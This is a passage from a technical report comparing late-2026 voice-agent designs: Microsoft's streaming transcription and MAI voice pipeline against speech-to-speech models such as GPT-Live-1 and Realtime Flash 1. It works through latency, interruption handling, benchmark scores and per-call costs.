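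A company that wants a fuller record can run the recording through the batch model after the call. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) lists a price of $0.10 per hour of audio, or 1.7 cents for ten minutes, and Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) lists the same price for the successor.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a caller asks an airline's agent, "Can I move my Friday flight to Saturday morning?" The phone system sends the audio to the transcription model in short pieces while the caller is speaking. A little over 100 ms after the first audio arrives, the model starts producing partial transcripts. An early one might read "Can I move my fry", which the model corrects to "Can I move my Friday flight" once more audio arrives. Microsoft says, based on an internal test, that words appear about twice as fast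 in dictation and captioning as with the closest competitor.

The agent then has to decide whether the caller has finished speaking. The simplest way is to wait for a fixed period of silence. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* also describes a second method, in which a model judges from the words whether the caller has finished. "Can I move my Friday flight to" is unfinished, so an agent using this method can wait through a pause that would otherwise trigger a reply.

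Developers can use both approaches in Voice Live, Microsoft's service for building voice agents. The examples in Microsoft's *How to use the Voice Live API* set the required silence to 200 or 500 ms. An optional model checks whether the sentence seems complete and, if it doesn't, gives the caller more time, up to one second by default. The *Turns overview* for LiveKit, a toolkit for voice agents, recommends a detector that uses both the sound and the meaning of the speech. LiveKit can also adjust the wait during the conversation based on the length of the caller's pauses.

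Once the turn is over, the language model receives the transcript, looks up the flights and begins its reply with "Yes, there are two flights on Saturday morning." The agent sends that sentence to Flash without waiting for the next one. At 20 ms per token, a 20-token sentence takes 400 ms to write but about six seconds to say, so each new sentence is ready long before the previous one ends.

The caller therefore waits only for the first sentence. The slower start of MAI-Voice-2.1 also adds delay only before that sentence, because the agent can generate later ones during playback. A developer can shorten the wait by telling the language model to open with a short sentence. A ten-token opening would take 200 ms instead of 400 ms.

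### The delay, stage by stage

The table adds up the delay after the caller's last word, assuming that the language model takes 400 ms to produce its first sentence and that Microsoft's latency figures for the voices measure the time to the first sound.

| Stage | With Flash | With MAI-Voice-2.1 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final transcript | 130 ms | 130 ms | Artificial Analysis |
| First sentence of the reply | 400 ms | 400 ms | Assumption |
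| First sound | 45 ms | 550 ms | Microsoft AI |
| Total | 575 ms | 1,080 ms | |

With Flash, the language model accounts for 70% of the total delay. Making Flash instantaneous would save only 45 ms, while doubling the language model's speed would save 200 ms. With MAI-Voice-2.1, the voice model accounts for just over half of the delay. If the language model spent two seconds reasoning before it answered, it would account for most of the delay with either voice model, and few callers would notice which one the developer had chosen.

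The Flash total is just below 600 ms, the point after which people start to suspect an unwelcome answer, but it omits two delays. If the agent waits for 500 ms of silence before it acts, and the network adds 60 ms each for the language model and the voice, the totals become 1,195 ms with Flash and 1,700 ms with MAI-Voice-2.1. The silence is the longest part of the Flash delay, and it doesn't depend on the speed of any of the three models.

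Reducing the silence to 200 ms lowers the totals to 895 and 1,400 ms, but the agent will interrupt more often when callers pause to think. People tend to pause between groups of digits when reading out a card number, so a developer might use a short silence for yes-or-no questions and a longer one for numbers.

Flash's 45 ms is the least certain figure in the table. OpenRouter's timings of the earlier models suggest that Flash could take about 750 ms to start through that reseller. The total, excluding end-of-turn detection, would then be 1,280 ms, and the voice would again be the slowest part. A developer should time the whole system where it will run before relying on the published figures.

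### Starting before the turn is over

Partial transcripts let the agent do some of this work early. Once the caller has said "Can I move my Friday flight", the agent can look up the booking. If the lookup takes 300 ms and the caller needs another second to finish the sentence, the lookup adds nothing to the delay.

The agent can also draft its reply during the silence it uses to detect the end of the turn. Leaving out network time, this is how the first sentence would proceed with Flash and a required silence of 500 ms:

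| Time after the caller's last word | Event |
|---|---|
| 130 ms | The transcript arrives and the language model starts a draft |
| 500 ms | The silence is long enough to end the turn |
| 530 ms | The first sentence of the draft is ready and goes to Flash |
| 575 ms | The caller hears the reply |

If the agent had waited for the turn to end before requesting the final transcript, the reply would have begun after 1,075 ms. Drafting early saves half a second, about as much as choosing Flash over MAI-Voice-2.1 does.

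Some of this work is wasted when the caller changes the request. Suppose the caller says "to Saturday morning", pauses for 300 ms and adds "no, make it Sunday". The agent has to cancel its draft, discard the Saturday flights and start again. This wastes one database query and part of a language-model request, but no speech, because the agent had not yet sent anything to Flash.

Frequent false starts can still be expensive. An agent that abandoned one draft in every turn would send the conversation to the language model twice as often, which could nearly double the language model's share of the bill. Developers can limit this cost by starting a draft only when the user's sentence looks complete.

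An agent should use partial transcripts only for steps that it can safely discard. Before it changes anything, it should wait for the final transcript and preferably the caller's confirmation. Looking up Saturday flights does no harm if the caller wants Sunday, but changing the booking to Saturday might cost the caller a fee.

Le Fil IA and 李 both give the WER of the first partial transcript as 2.5%, the same as for the final one. Artificial Analysis defines the first partial transcript as the first to arrive after speech has ended, so the score applies to the transcript 0.12 seconds after the caller's last word, when the model has heard the whole sentence. Le Fil IA infers that an agent can begin reasoning before the caller finishes, but the benchmark doesn't measure how reliable transcripts are at that point. A partial transcript from the middle of a sentence may well contain more errors.

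环球网's *微软推出流式转录模型 MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming* (2026) gives a slightly different partial WER of 2.8%. The difference is about three words in a thousand, too small to affect how a developer would build the agent.

### When the caller interrupts

The agent has to keep listening while it speaks, because callers often interrupt once they have heard what they need. According to Liang (2026), in *Configuring Noise Detection and Barge‑In with Azure Voice Live API*, Voice Live detects the caller's speech, immediately stops the agent's audio and discards whatever it has not yet played. It then treats the caller's words as the new turn. Developers have to switch this behaviour on, and Liang lists forgetting to do so as a common mistake.

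When a caller interrupts, the agent needs to stop speaking and correct its record of the conversation. Suppose the agent is saying, "The first flight leaves at 7:40 and the second at 10:15", and the caller says "that one" straight after "7:40". The language model generated the whole sentence, so its record contains both flights, and it might interpret "that one" as the 10:15. LiveKit avoids this by cutting the record back to the part that the caller heard.

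To make that cut accurately, the software needs the time at which the agent spoke each word. Voice Live can supply these times for Azure voices, though a developer should check that it also does so for the MAI voices. These times are different from the word timestamps that MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming lacks, which would give the times of the caller's words.

Callers often murmur "mm" or "yeah" to show that they are listening. Voice Live can mistake these sounds for interruptions because, by default, it needs only 80 ms of speech to detect that someone has started talking. Microsoft offers a filter that ignores such words while the agent is speaking, but the agent will then also miss a real answer, such as a "yeah" spoken just before it finishes asking "Shall I book the 7:40?"

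LiveKit tries to tell the two apart from the sound of the caller's voice. It also handles false alarms, in which the software detects speech but the transcription model returns no words. The agent stops, waits (two seconds in LiveKit's example) and resumes where it left off. The agent's own voice can also cause a false alarm if the caller's microphone picks it up from a loudspeaker, so Voice Live has an option to remove the echo.

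Silencing the agent doesn't undo anything it has already done. If the caller says "wait" while the agent is changing the booking, the change may still go through. LiveKit lets developers turn off interruptions during a particular action or sentence, such as the booking change or a notice that the caller is speaking to an AI.

Speech that goes unheard when a caller interrupts costs very little. Suppose the agent has sent Flash a 300-character reply, which takes 20 seconds to say, and the caller interrupts after five seconds. About 225 characters go unheard, at a cost of a third of a cent. Sending the reply one sentence at a time reduces this cost.

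### The cost of a ten-minute call

Suppose a call lasts ten minutes and the agent speaks for half of it, at 900 characters a minute. The transcription model has to run for the full ten minutes, because the caller might interrupt at any time. At $0.54 an hour, that costs $0.09. The agent speaks 4,500 characters, which cost $0.068 with Flash at $15 per million characters, or $0.099 with MAI-Voice-2.1 at $22.

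| | With Flash | With MAI-Voice-2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription, 10 minutes | $0.090 | $0.090 |
| Speech, 4,500 characters | $0.068 | $0.099 |
| Total before the language model | $0.158 | $0.189 |

Transcription is the larger part of the bill with Flash and almost half of it with MAI-Voice-2.1. Choosing Flash saves about three cents a call, or $31,500 over a million calls. A developer could save more by detecting speech on their own server and sending only the caller's half of the audio to Microsoft. If Microsoft charges only for the audio it receives, transcription would cost 4.5 cents a call. However, the detector might cut off the first syllable when a caller interrupts.

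The language model could cost about as much as the voice. It has no memory between requests, so the agent typically sends the instructions and the conversation so far with every turn. Suppose a call has 20 turns, the instructions take 2,000 tokens and the conversation averages another 1,000. The call uses 60,000 input tokens and about 1,000 output tokens. At hypothetical prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the language model adds 6.5 cents and brings the Flash total to about 22 cents, not including the phone line. A larger language model could easily cost several times as much as this one.

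### How the prices compare

Microsoft AI introduced the batch model in September as the world's cheapest speech recognition model. The streaming model costs 5.4 times as much per hour, and several rivals cost less. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 priced at $9 per 1,000 minutes, above rivals* (2026) quotes a comparison by Artificial Analysis, in which the streaming model's price is level with that of Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live and more than twice that of Cartesia's Ink-2. 李 and Le Fil IA give further prices from early October. The last column shows the cost of the ten-minute call with each transcription model and Flash.

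| Transcription model | WER | Delay to final text | Price per hour | Call with Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | 2.5% | 0.13 s | $0.54 | 15.8 cents |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 (xAI) | 2.7% | 0.49 s | $0.20 | 10.1 cents |
| Muse Voice Transcribe (Meta) | 3.1% | 0.16 s | $0.18 | 9.8 cents |
| Scribe v2 Realtime (ElevenLabs) | 3.6% | 0.14 s | $0.39 | 13.3 cents |
| Ink-2 (Cartesia) | 4.0% | 0.07 s | $0.24 | 10.8 cents |
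| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live (Google) | 4.0% | – | $0.54 | 15.8 cents |

Replacing Microsoft's transcription model with Meta's would save six cents a call, nearly twice the saving from choosing Flash over MAI-Voice-2.1. Meta's model is only 30 ms slower, but at these error rates it would get four or five more words wrong for a caller who speaks for five minutes, or about 750 words. Microsoft's model is worth the extra six cents if its accuracy prevents even an occasional transfer to a human agent. For simple calls, such as confirming an appointment, Meta's may be good enough.

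Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 is the closest rival on accuracy, with one or two more errors per call. It saves nearly as much as Meta's model, but its extra 360 ms per reply would add about seven seconds of silence over 20 replies. The $0.20 price comes only from Le Fil IA, so a developer should check it.

At $9 per 1,000 minutes, Microsoft's streaming model looks less extreme against the whole market, where Artificial Analysis found prices from $2 to $17 in June. The cheapest model, from Soniox, got 11.9% of words wrong, nearly five times Microsoft's error rate.

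The $0.54 price also lasts only until the end of 2026, and Microsoft's product page doesn't give the price that will follow. Every increase of $0.10 an hour would add 1.7 cents to the ten-minute call. If the price doubled, the call with Flash would cost about 25 cents, and transcription would account for nearly three-quarters of that. A company that signs a fixed-price contract with its own customers for 2027 should allow for a possible increase.

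Speech prices are harder to judge, because Microsoft doesn't name the models that it says Flash undercuts by about 60%. If a developer used Meta's transcription at three cents a call, another company's voice model could cost up to $28 per million characters before the total exceeded that of Microsoft's transcription with Flash. The two Microsoft models together are therefore not an obvious bargain, even if Flash is cheap on its own. A developer can also use Flash without buying Microsoft's transcription.

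A company may care more about preview status than about a few cents. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Takes on OpenAI and Google With 10-Cent AI Transcription*, which covers the batch model, Microsoft classes MAI-Transcribe as a public preview, as it did the MAI-Voice family in June. If that classification includes the streaming model, that model also comes without a service guarantee.

### Languages the agent can transcribe but not speak

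The transcription model supports 60 languages, including all 23 that the October voices support, so the agent can transcribe every language it speaks. The other 37 include Arabic, Bengali, Greek, Hebrew, Japanese, Persian, Swahili, Tamil, Ukrainian and Urdu. If a caller asks a question in Ukrainian, the agent can transcribe it and the language model can probably write a good answer in Ukrainian, but neither Flash nor MAI-Voice-2.1 officially supports the language.

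The developer could work around this by having the agent answer in a language that the caller also understands, send the reply as a text message, or pass the call to a person. The agent could also use another model's voice for the missing languages, but the caller would then hear a different speaker, losing part of the benefit of a single Microsoft voice that keeps its identity across languages. Automatic language detection lets the agent recognise the problem in the caller's first sentence.

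End-of-turn detection narrows the choice of languages further. Microsoft's documentation from before the October release lists ten languages for the Voice Live model that detects whether a sentence is complete: English, Spanish, French, Italian, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Chinese, Korean and Hindi. The October voices support all of these except Japanese, so unless Microsoft has since extended the list, only nine languages have live transcription, an October voice and this form of turn detection.

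A Danish or Vietnamese agent in Voice Live would have to rely on the other signals, mainly silence. The developer would probably need to set a longer wait to avoid cutting callers off. An extra 300 ms of silence in every turn would cancel more than half of Flash's time saving over MAI-Voice-2.1.

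## November and December 2026: speech-to-speech models as an alternative

Seven weeks after the October launch, Microsoft announced two speech-to-speech models, MAI-Realtime-1 and Microsoft Realtime Flash 1. One such model could replace all three models in the October pipeline. Microsoft also began offering OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, which can listen while it speaks.

The October pipeline is much cheaper than GPT-Live-1. Excluding language model costs, ten minutes cost about 16 cents with Flash and 50 cents with GPT-Live-1. But GPT-Live-1 detects the caller's tone of voice and handles overlapping speech, which a pipeline does poorly.

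### MAI-Realtime-1 and Microsoft Realtime Flash 1

Microsoft AI released MAI-Realtime-1 on 17 November 2026 at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference. gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) lists it beside models for coding, security and images. The website hosting Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) describes the model's purpose as "Natural speech-to-speech conversations".

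The fullest descriptions are of a test version from August. *微软测试首款自研全双工AI语音模型MAI Realtime* (钟, 2026) describes that version as full duplex, with two voices, Victoria and Grant, and support for 16 languages, which it could detect and switch between during a conversation. Enterprise DNA (2026), a company that sells voice agents, puts the number of languages at 18. It adds that the model could search the web during a call and that businesses could adjust how it responded to interruptions. Both accounts rely on the same report by the news site TestingCatalog, so neither confirms the other.

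If MAI-Realtime-1 still supports the 16 languages, it would offer two that the October voices lack, Arabic and Japanese. It would lack nine that those voices support, including Czech, Polish and Swedish. The price, delay and final language list of the released version are unconfirmed. Testers in August could see the delay on a debugging panel, but 钟 gives no figure.

Microsoft announced Microsoft Realtime Flash 1 a day later, on 18 November, as a preview. Microsoft presents it as a low-cost model for customer support, appointment scheduling and routine service requests, aimed at companies that handle millions of calls a day.

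It is not clear whether Realtime Flash 1 and MAI-Realtime-1 are the same model, but Realtime Flash 1 is more likely a smaller relative. Microsoft usually uses "Flash" for a smaller, separate model, as with MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash. It also describes GPT-Live-1 as full duplex, meaning it can listen while speaking, but doesn't use the term for Realtime Flash 1, although this ability was the main feature of the MAI Realtime test version. The different prefixes don't rule out a single model, because Microsoft seems to use both "MAI" and "Microsoft" for another product, which gen-ai.news lists as "MAI Decision 1.1" and Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, calls Microsoft-Decision-1.1. Brady's summary of the models new to Foundry in November mentions neither Realtime Flash 1 nor MAI-Realtime-1.

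### What the τ³-Voice scores measure

Microsoft's main evidence for Realtime Flash 1 is its score on τ³-Voice, a benchmark of spoken customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The score, called pass@1, is the percentage of tasks that the agent completes on the first attempt. It reflects the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as its understanding of speech, but not how pleasant its voice sounds.

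In Microsoft's internal test, Realtime Flash 1 scored 70.9 and OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.1 scored 63.7. The smaller GPT-realtime-2.1-Mini was 39.2 points behind Microsoft's model, which puts it at 31.7. The lead over the full-size OpenAI model was uneven:

| Tasks | Realtime Flash 1 compared with GPT-realtime-2.1 |
|---|---|
| Telecom | +16.6 points |
| Retail | +3.5 points |
| Airline | −6.0 points |
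| Average reported by Microsoft | +7.2 points |

The simple average of the three differences is 4.7 points, not the reported 7.2. Microsoft would get 7.2 by counting every task equally if airline tasks made up about 18% of the test and the other two groups were equal in size. OpenAI gives the three areas equal weight in its own headline score for the benchmark, so the two companies' averages may not be comparable.

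The scores for each type of task matter more to most buyers than the average. An airline would have done better with GPT-realtime-2.1, while most of Microsoft's lead comes from telecom tasks. Even the agent with the better average failed about three tasks in ten. The tasks may be harder than ordinary calls, but a company would still need a way to pass failed requests to a person.

GPT-realtime-2.1 was also no longer OpenAI's strongest voice system. In September, OpenAI had claimed first place on the benchmark for GPT-Live-1 combined with GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable language model. That combination probably costs far more to run than Realtime Flash 1, so the two may not compete for the same calls.

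### GPT-Live-1

OpenAI brought GPT-Live to ChatGPT in July 2026 and opened GPT-Live-1 to developers on 10 September. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how GPT-Live can say "mhmm" while the user is talking, without taking over the conversation.

In this system, a voice model handles the conversation, and a separate language model, called the backend, does the harder reasoning and uses tools. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains why OpenAI arranged it this way. In earlier systems, the main model could start only after a separate end-of-turn detector had detected that the user had finished. GPT-Live's voice model receives sound continuously and decides for itself when to speak.

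Suppose a caller asks an airline's agent to move a Friday flight to Saturday. The voice model sends the backend a request to look up Saturday flights and meanwhile tells the caller it is checking. If the caller adds "actually, make it Sunday", the voice model receives this at once and can send a new request. The Saturday lookup is still wasted, as it would be in a pipeline, but the conversation continues without a pause.

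The backend must still be reasonably quick. Uberti and Malkani concede that the voice model can't hide an arbitrarily slow response. OpenAI therefore starts a backend session when the call begins and loads the conversation's initial context into it, so the backend doesn't have to process all that text when the first request arrives.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists a price of $0.05 a minute, charged by the second, with the backend and its tools billed separately. It also lists limits on simultaneous sessions, from 25 for the lowest paying tier to 500 for the highest. A company with a million ten-minute calls a month would average about 230 calls at once. The highest limit would cover that average but perhaps not the busiest hours.

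OpenAI opened an improved version, GPT-Live-1.1, to developers on 19 November at the same price. According to 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), it is better at letters and digits and keeps its voice and accent more consistent when it switches languages. OpenAI also added a standby mode to both versions. The developer sets a period of silence, from 5 to 60 seconds, after which the model stops computing but keeps the line open. The price then falls to $0.02 a minute until someone speaks.

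### Voice agents in Foundry

Microsoft made voice agents in Foundry Agent Service generally available on 18 November. This is a managed service for building a voice agent, connecting it to a company's data and telephone system, and monitoring its calls. It works with Teams Phone, Twilio and Genesys, among others. Realtime Flash 1, one of the models in the service, is still in preview.

Developers can choose GPT-Live-1, Realtime Flash 1 or OpenAI's older realtime models there. GPT-Live-1 can hand tasks to agents that a company has already built in Foundry, so the company can add a voice to those agents without rebuilding them.

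It is unclear whether developers can also choose the October MAI voices. The first Flash model is probably an option, because it has been part of Voice Live since July and Microsoft connected Voice Live to Foundry agents in June, but its successor may not be. A company that wants Harper's voice in 23 languages should check that it is available before committing to the service.

### Tone and timing

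Unlike the language model in a pipeline, a speech-to-speech model can detect whether a caller who says "Fine, Saturday then" sounds cheerful or resigned, so it could offer a resigned caller another option.

GPT-Live-1 keeps only part of this advantage. OpenAI describes the backend, which does the harder reasoning, as a text model. The caller's irritation can change how the agent speaks, but it will affect a refund decision only if the voice model describes it to the backend in text.

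Full duplex could help most with timing. In the earlier example of a pipeline with Flash, a fixed 500 ms of silence accounted for much of the 1,195 ms delay. A full-duplex model doesn't need a fixed wait, so it can answer a plain yes-or-no question quickly and leave more time when the caller seems to be thinking.

The gain is smaller when the answer depends on a lookup. If the backend takes two seconds to find the flights, the caller waits at least two seconds for them with either design. GPT-Live-1 can fill the gap with a remark, and a pipeline can play a recorded "Let me check that for you", but only after it detects that the caller has finished.

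OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) makes the case against pipelines with several results. What each one shows depends on what OpenAI or its customer compared:

| Result for GPT-Live-1 | Compared with |
|---|---|
| 30 percentage points higher on Full Duplex Bench, which tests pauses, turn-taking and interruptions | GPT-realtime-2.1, another speech-to-speech model |
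| Almost 80% fewer interruptions of language learners, according to the tutoring company Speak | Earlier turn-based systems, of unspecified design |
| 80% less code, or 23,000 lines, according to a customer that handles conversations with patients | The customer's own pipeline |
| Better turn-taking and accuracy on restaurant calls, according to Yelp, with no figure | Yelp's "traditional voice architecture" |

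The first result compares speech-to-speech models with each other, not with a pipeline. It shows that full duplex helps even among these models, so merging the three models into one isn't enough to produce natural turn-taking. Speak's result is large and plausible, since learners often pause to search for a word. But a pipeline set to wait through longer silences would also interrupt them less, though it would reply more slowly, and Speak doesn't report how the delay changed.

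The code reduction is the only figure that clearly compares GPT-Live-1 with a pipeline, and it measures the developers' work rather than the caller's experience. If the 23,000 lines removed were 80% of the total, the customer had about 29,000 lines before and 6,000 after. Much of the removed code would have coordinated the three models when a caller paused or interrupted.

All these results come from OpenAI or from customers it chose to quote. None is an independent test of both designs on the same calls with the same language model, so a better result could come from a stronger language model rather than the design. A fairer test could, for example, run the October pipeline on τ³-Voice with GPT-6 Astra as its language model and compare it with GPT-Live-1 using the same backend. Any difference would then be mostly due to the voice layer.

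### Transcripts, faults and choice of parts

A pipeline's transcript is the exact text the language model acted on. If the agent transfers $50 when the caller said $15, an investigator can read the transcript and see whether the transcription model or the language model made the mistake.

GPT-Live-1 supplies transcripts too, but they are a by-product of the conversation. The voice model responds to the sound, so it may have processed "fifteen" correctly while the transcript has "fifty", or the reverse. Uberti and Malkani describe how, when speech overlaps, ChatGPT's server has to work out from partial transcripts and timing who is speaking, and whether an "okay" from the assistant should get its own line. The latest message's text, timing and even speaker can change as more sound arrives. ChatGPT therefore keeps a provisional version for the screen and a final one for its records, which is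 the version a bank would want its auditors to use.

Faults are also easier to isolate in a pipeline, because Foundry traces each stage of a call separately. With a single model, the trace can separate only the model from its tools. However, a single model has no handoffs between speech components that could fail.

Choice of language model is less of an advantage for pipelines than it used to be. GPT-Live-1 lets developers use another company's model as the backend, so a company can keep the language model it has already tested. GPT-Live-1 can also take a list of unusual terms to listen for, which MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming can't. Only a pipeline lets developers freely choose the transcriber and the voice. With a pipeline, an airline that has licensed an actor's voice can keep it when it changes its language model, while a custom voice for GPT-Live-1 has to be arranged with OpenAI's sales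 team.

Product names are becoming a poor guide to a product's design. ElevenLabs, a speech company, released two "Speech to Speech" models on 20 October, but Kim (2026), in *Introducing Eleven Realtime*, says they are built on a "cascaded architecture", another term for a pipeline. ElevenLabs has already chosen and adjusted the parts, which saves developers work, and customers can use any of its more than 17,000 voices. Developers who want an agent to detect tone of voice need to check whether the model that writes the reply receives sound or text.

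### What the difference costs

The table uses the same ten-minute call as before, in which the agent speaks for half the time. It leaves out the language model or backend.

| Voice layer | Cost of ten minutes |
|---|---|
| October pipeline with Flash | 15.8 cents |
| October pipeline with MAI-Voice-2.1 | 18.9 cents |
| GPT-Live-1, active throughout | 50 cents |
| GPT-Live-1, with three minutes on standby | 41 cents |

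The first and third rows differ by 34 cents a call. A clinic with 1,000 calls a month would pay about $340 more for GPT-Live-1, which is probably less than it would cost to have an engineer maintain a pipeline. At a million calls a month the difference is $342,000, enough to pay a team of engineers. Including the cost of the language model could narrow the gap slightly, because GPT-Live-1 can handle simple remarks without using its backend.

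Realtime Flash 1 could change this calculation. Microsoft charges for it at Voice Live's Lite rate, the tier where it had earlier placed small models such as GPT-5-Nano and Phi-4-Mini. The rate per minute is unconfirmed, so it can't yet be compared with the pipeline's. If ten minutes costs close to 16 cents, the October models would lose their price advantage for routine telecom and retail calls, leaving the transcript, the voices and the choice of language model as their advantages.

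### The October models at the end of the year

There is no sign of a successor to MAI-Voice-2.1 or its Flash version as of early December. Microsoft announced more expressive voices for Foundry on 18 November, but it is unclear whether the MAI voices are among them.

Microsoft did update its transcription model, releasing MAI-Transcribe-2.5 in public preview on 3 December. It supports 65 languages and costs $0.10 an hour. Developers can give it up to 10,000 terms to listen for, such as drug names or part numbers. Microsoft reports an average word error rate of 4.5% across 64 languages on the FLEURS benchmark. According to 李, Microsoft had reported 5.2% for MAI-Transcribe-2, though the two averages may cover different languages.

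Microsoft recommends the new model as the "listening layer" of a voice agent, paired with the MAI voices, but doesn't say whether it transcribes live. The evidence suggests it doesn't, since Microsoft gives its speed as under six seconds for an hour of audio, a measure used for finished recordings. It also has the same price as the batch model it succeeds, while the streaming model is much more expensive.

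A batch model can still work in a voice agent if the agent records each turn and sends it for transcription when the caller stops speaking. For a ten-minute call, that would cut the cost of transcription from 9 cents to at most 1.7 cents, and the total with Flash to about 8.4 cents. The agent would have no partial transcripts, so it couldn't look up a booking or draft a reply before the end of the turn. Microsoft also doesn't give the delay for a single short turn, which matters more here than the speed on an hour of audio. A developer who wants the lower price should time a few hundred real turns first.

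OpenRouter lists 31 December 2026 as the last day for the older MAI-Voice-2-Flash, and the unofficial copy of its listing gives the same date for MAI-Voice-2. OpenRouter gets MAI-Voice-2-Flash from a single provider, so the date probably reflects Microsoft's plans, but Foundry customers should confirm it with Microsoft.

Moving to the October models doesn't raise the list price, but a developer has to check that the same voices and styles exist, that names and amounts still sound right and, for a copied voice, that the existing profile works with the new model. The introductory price of MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming ends at the same time, so a company that uses the whole pipeline may have to change voice models and pay a new transcription price in the same week.
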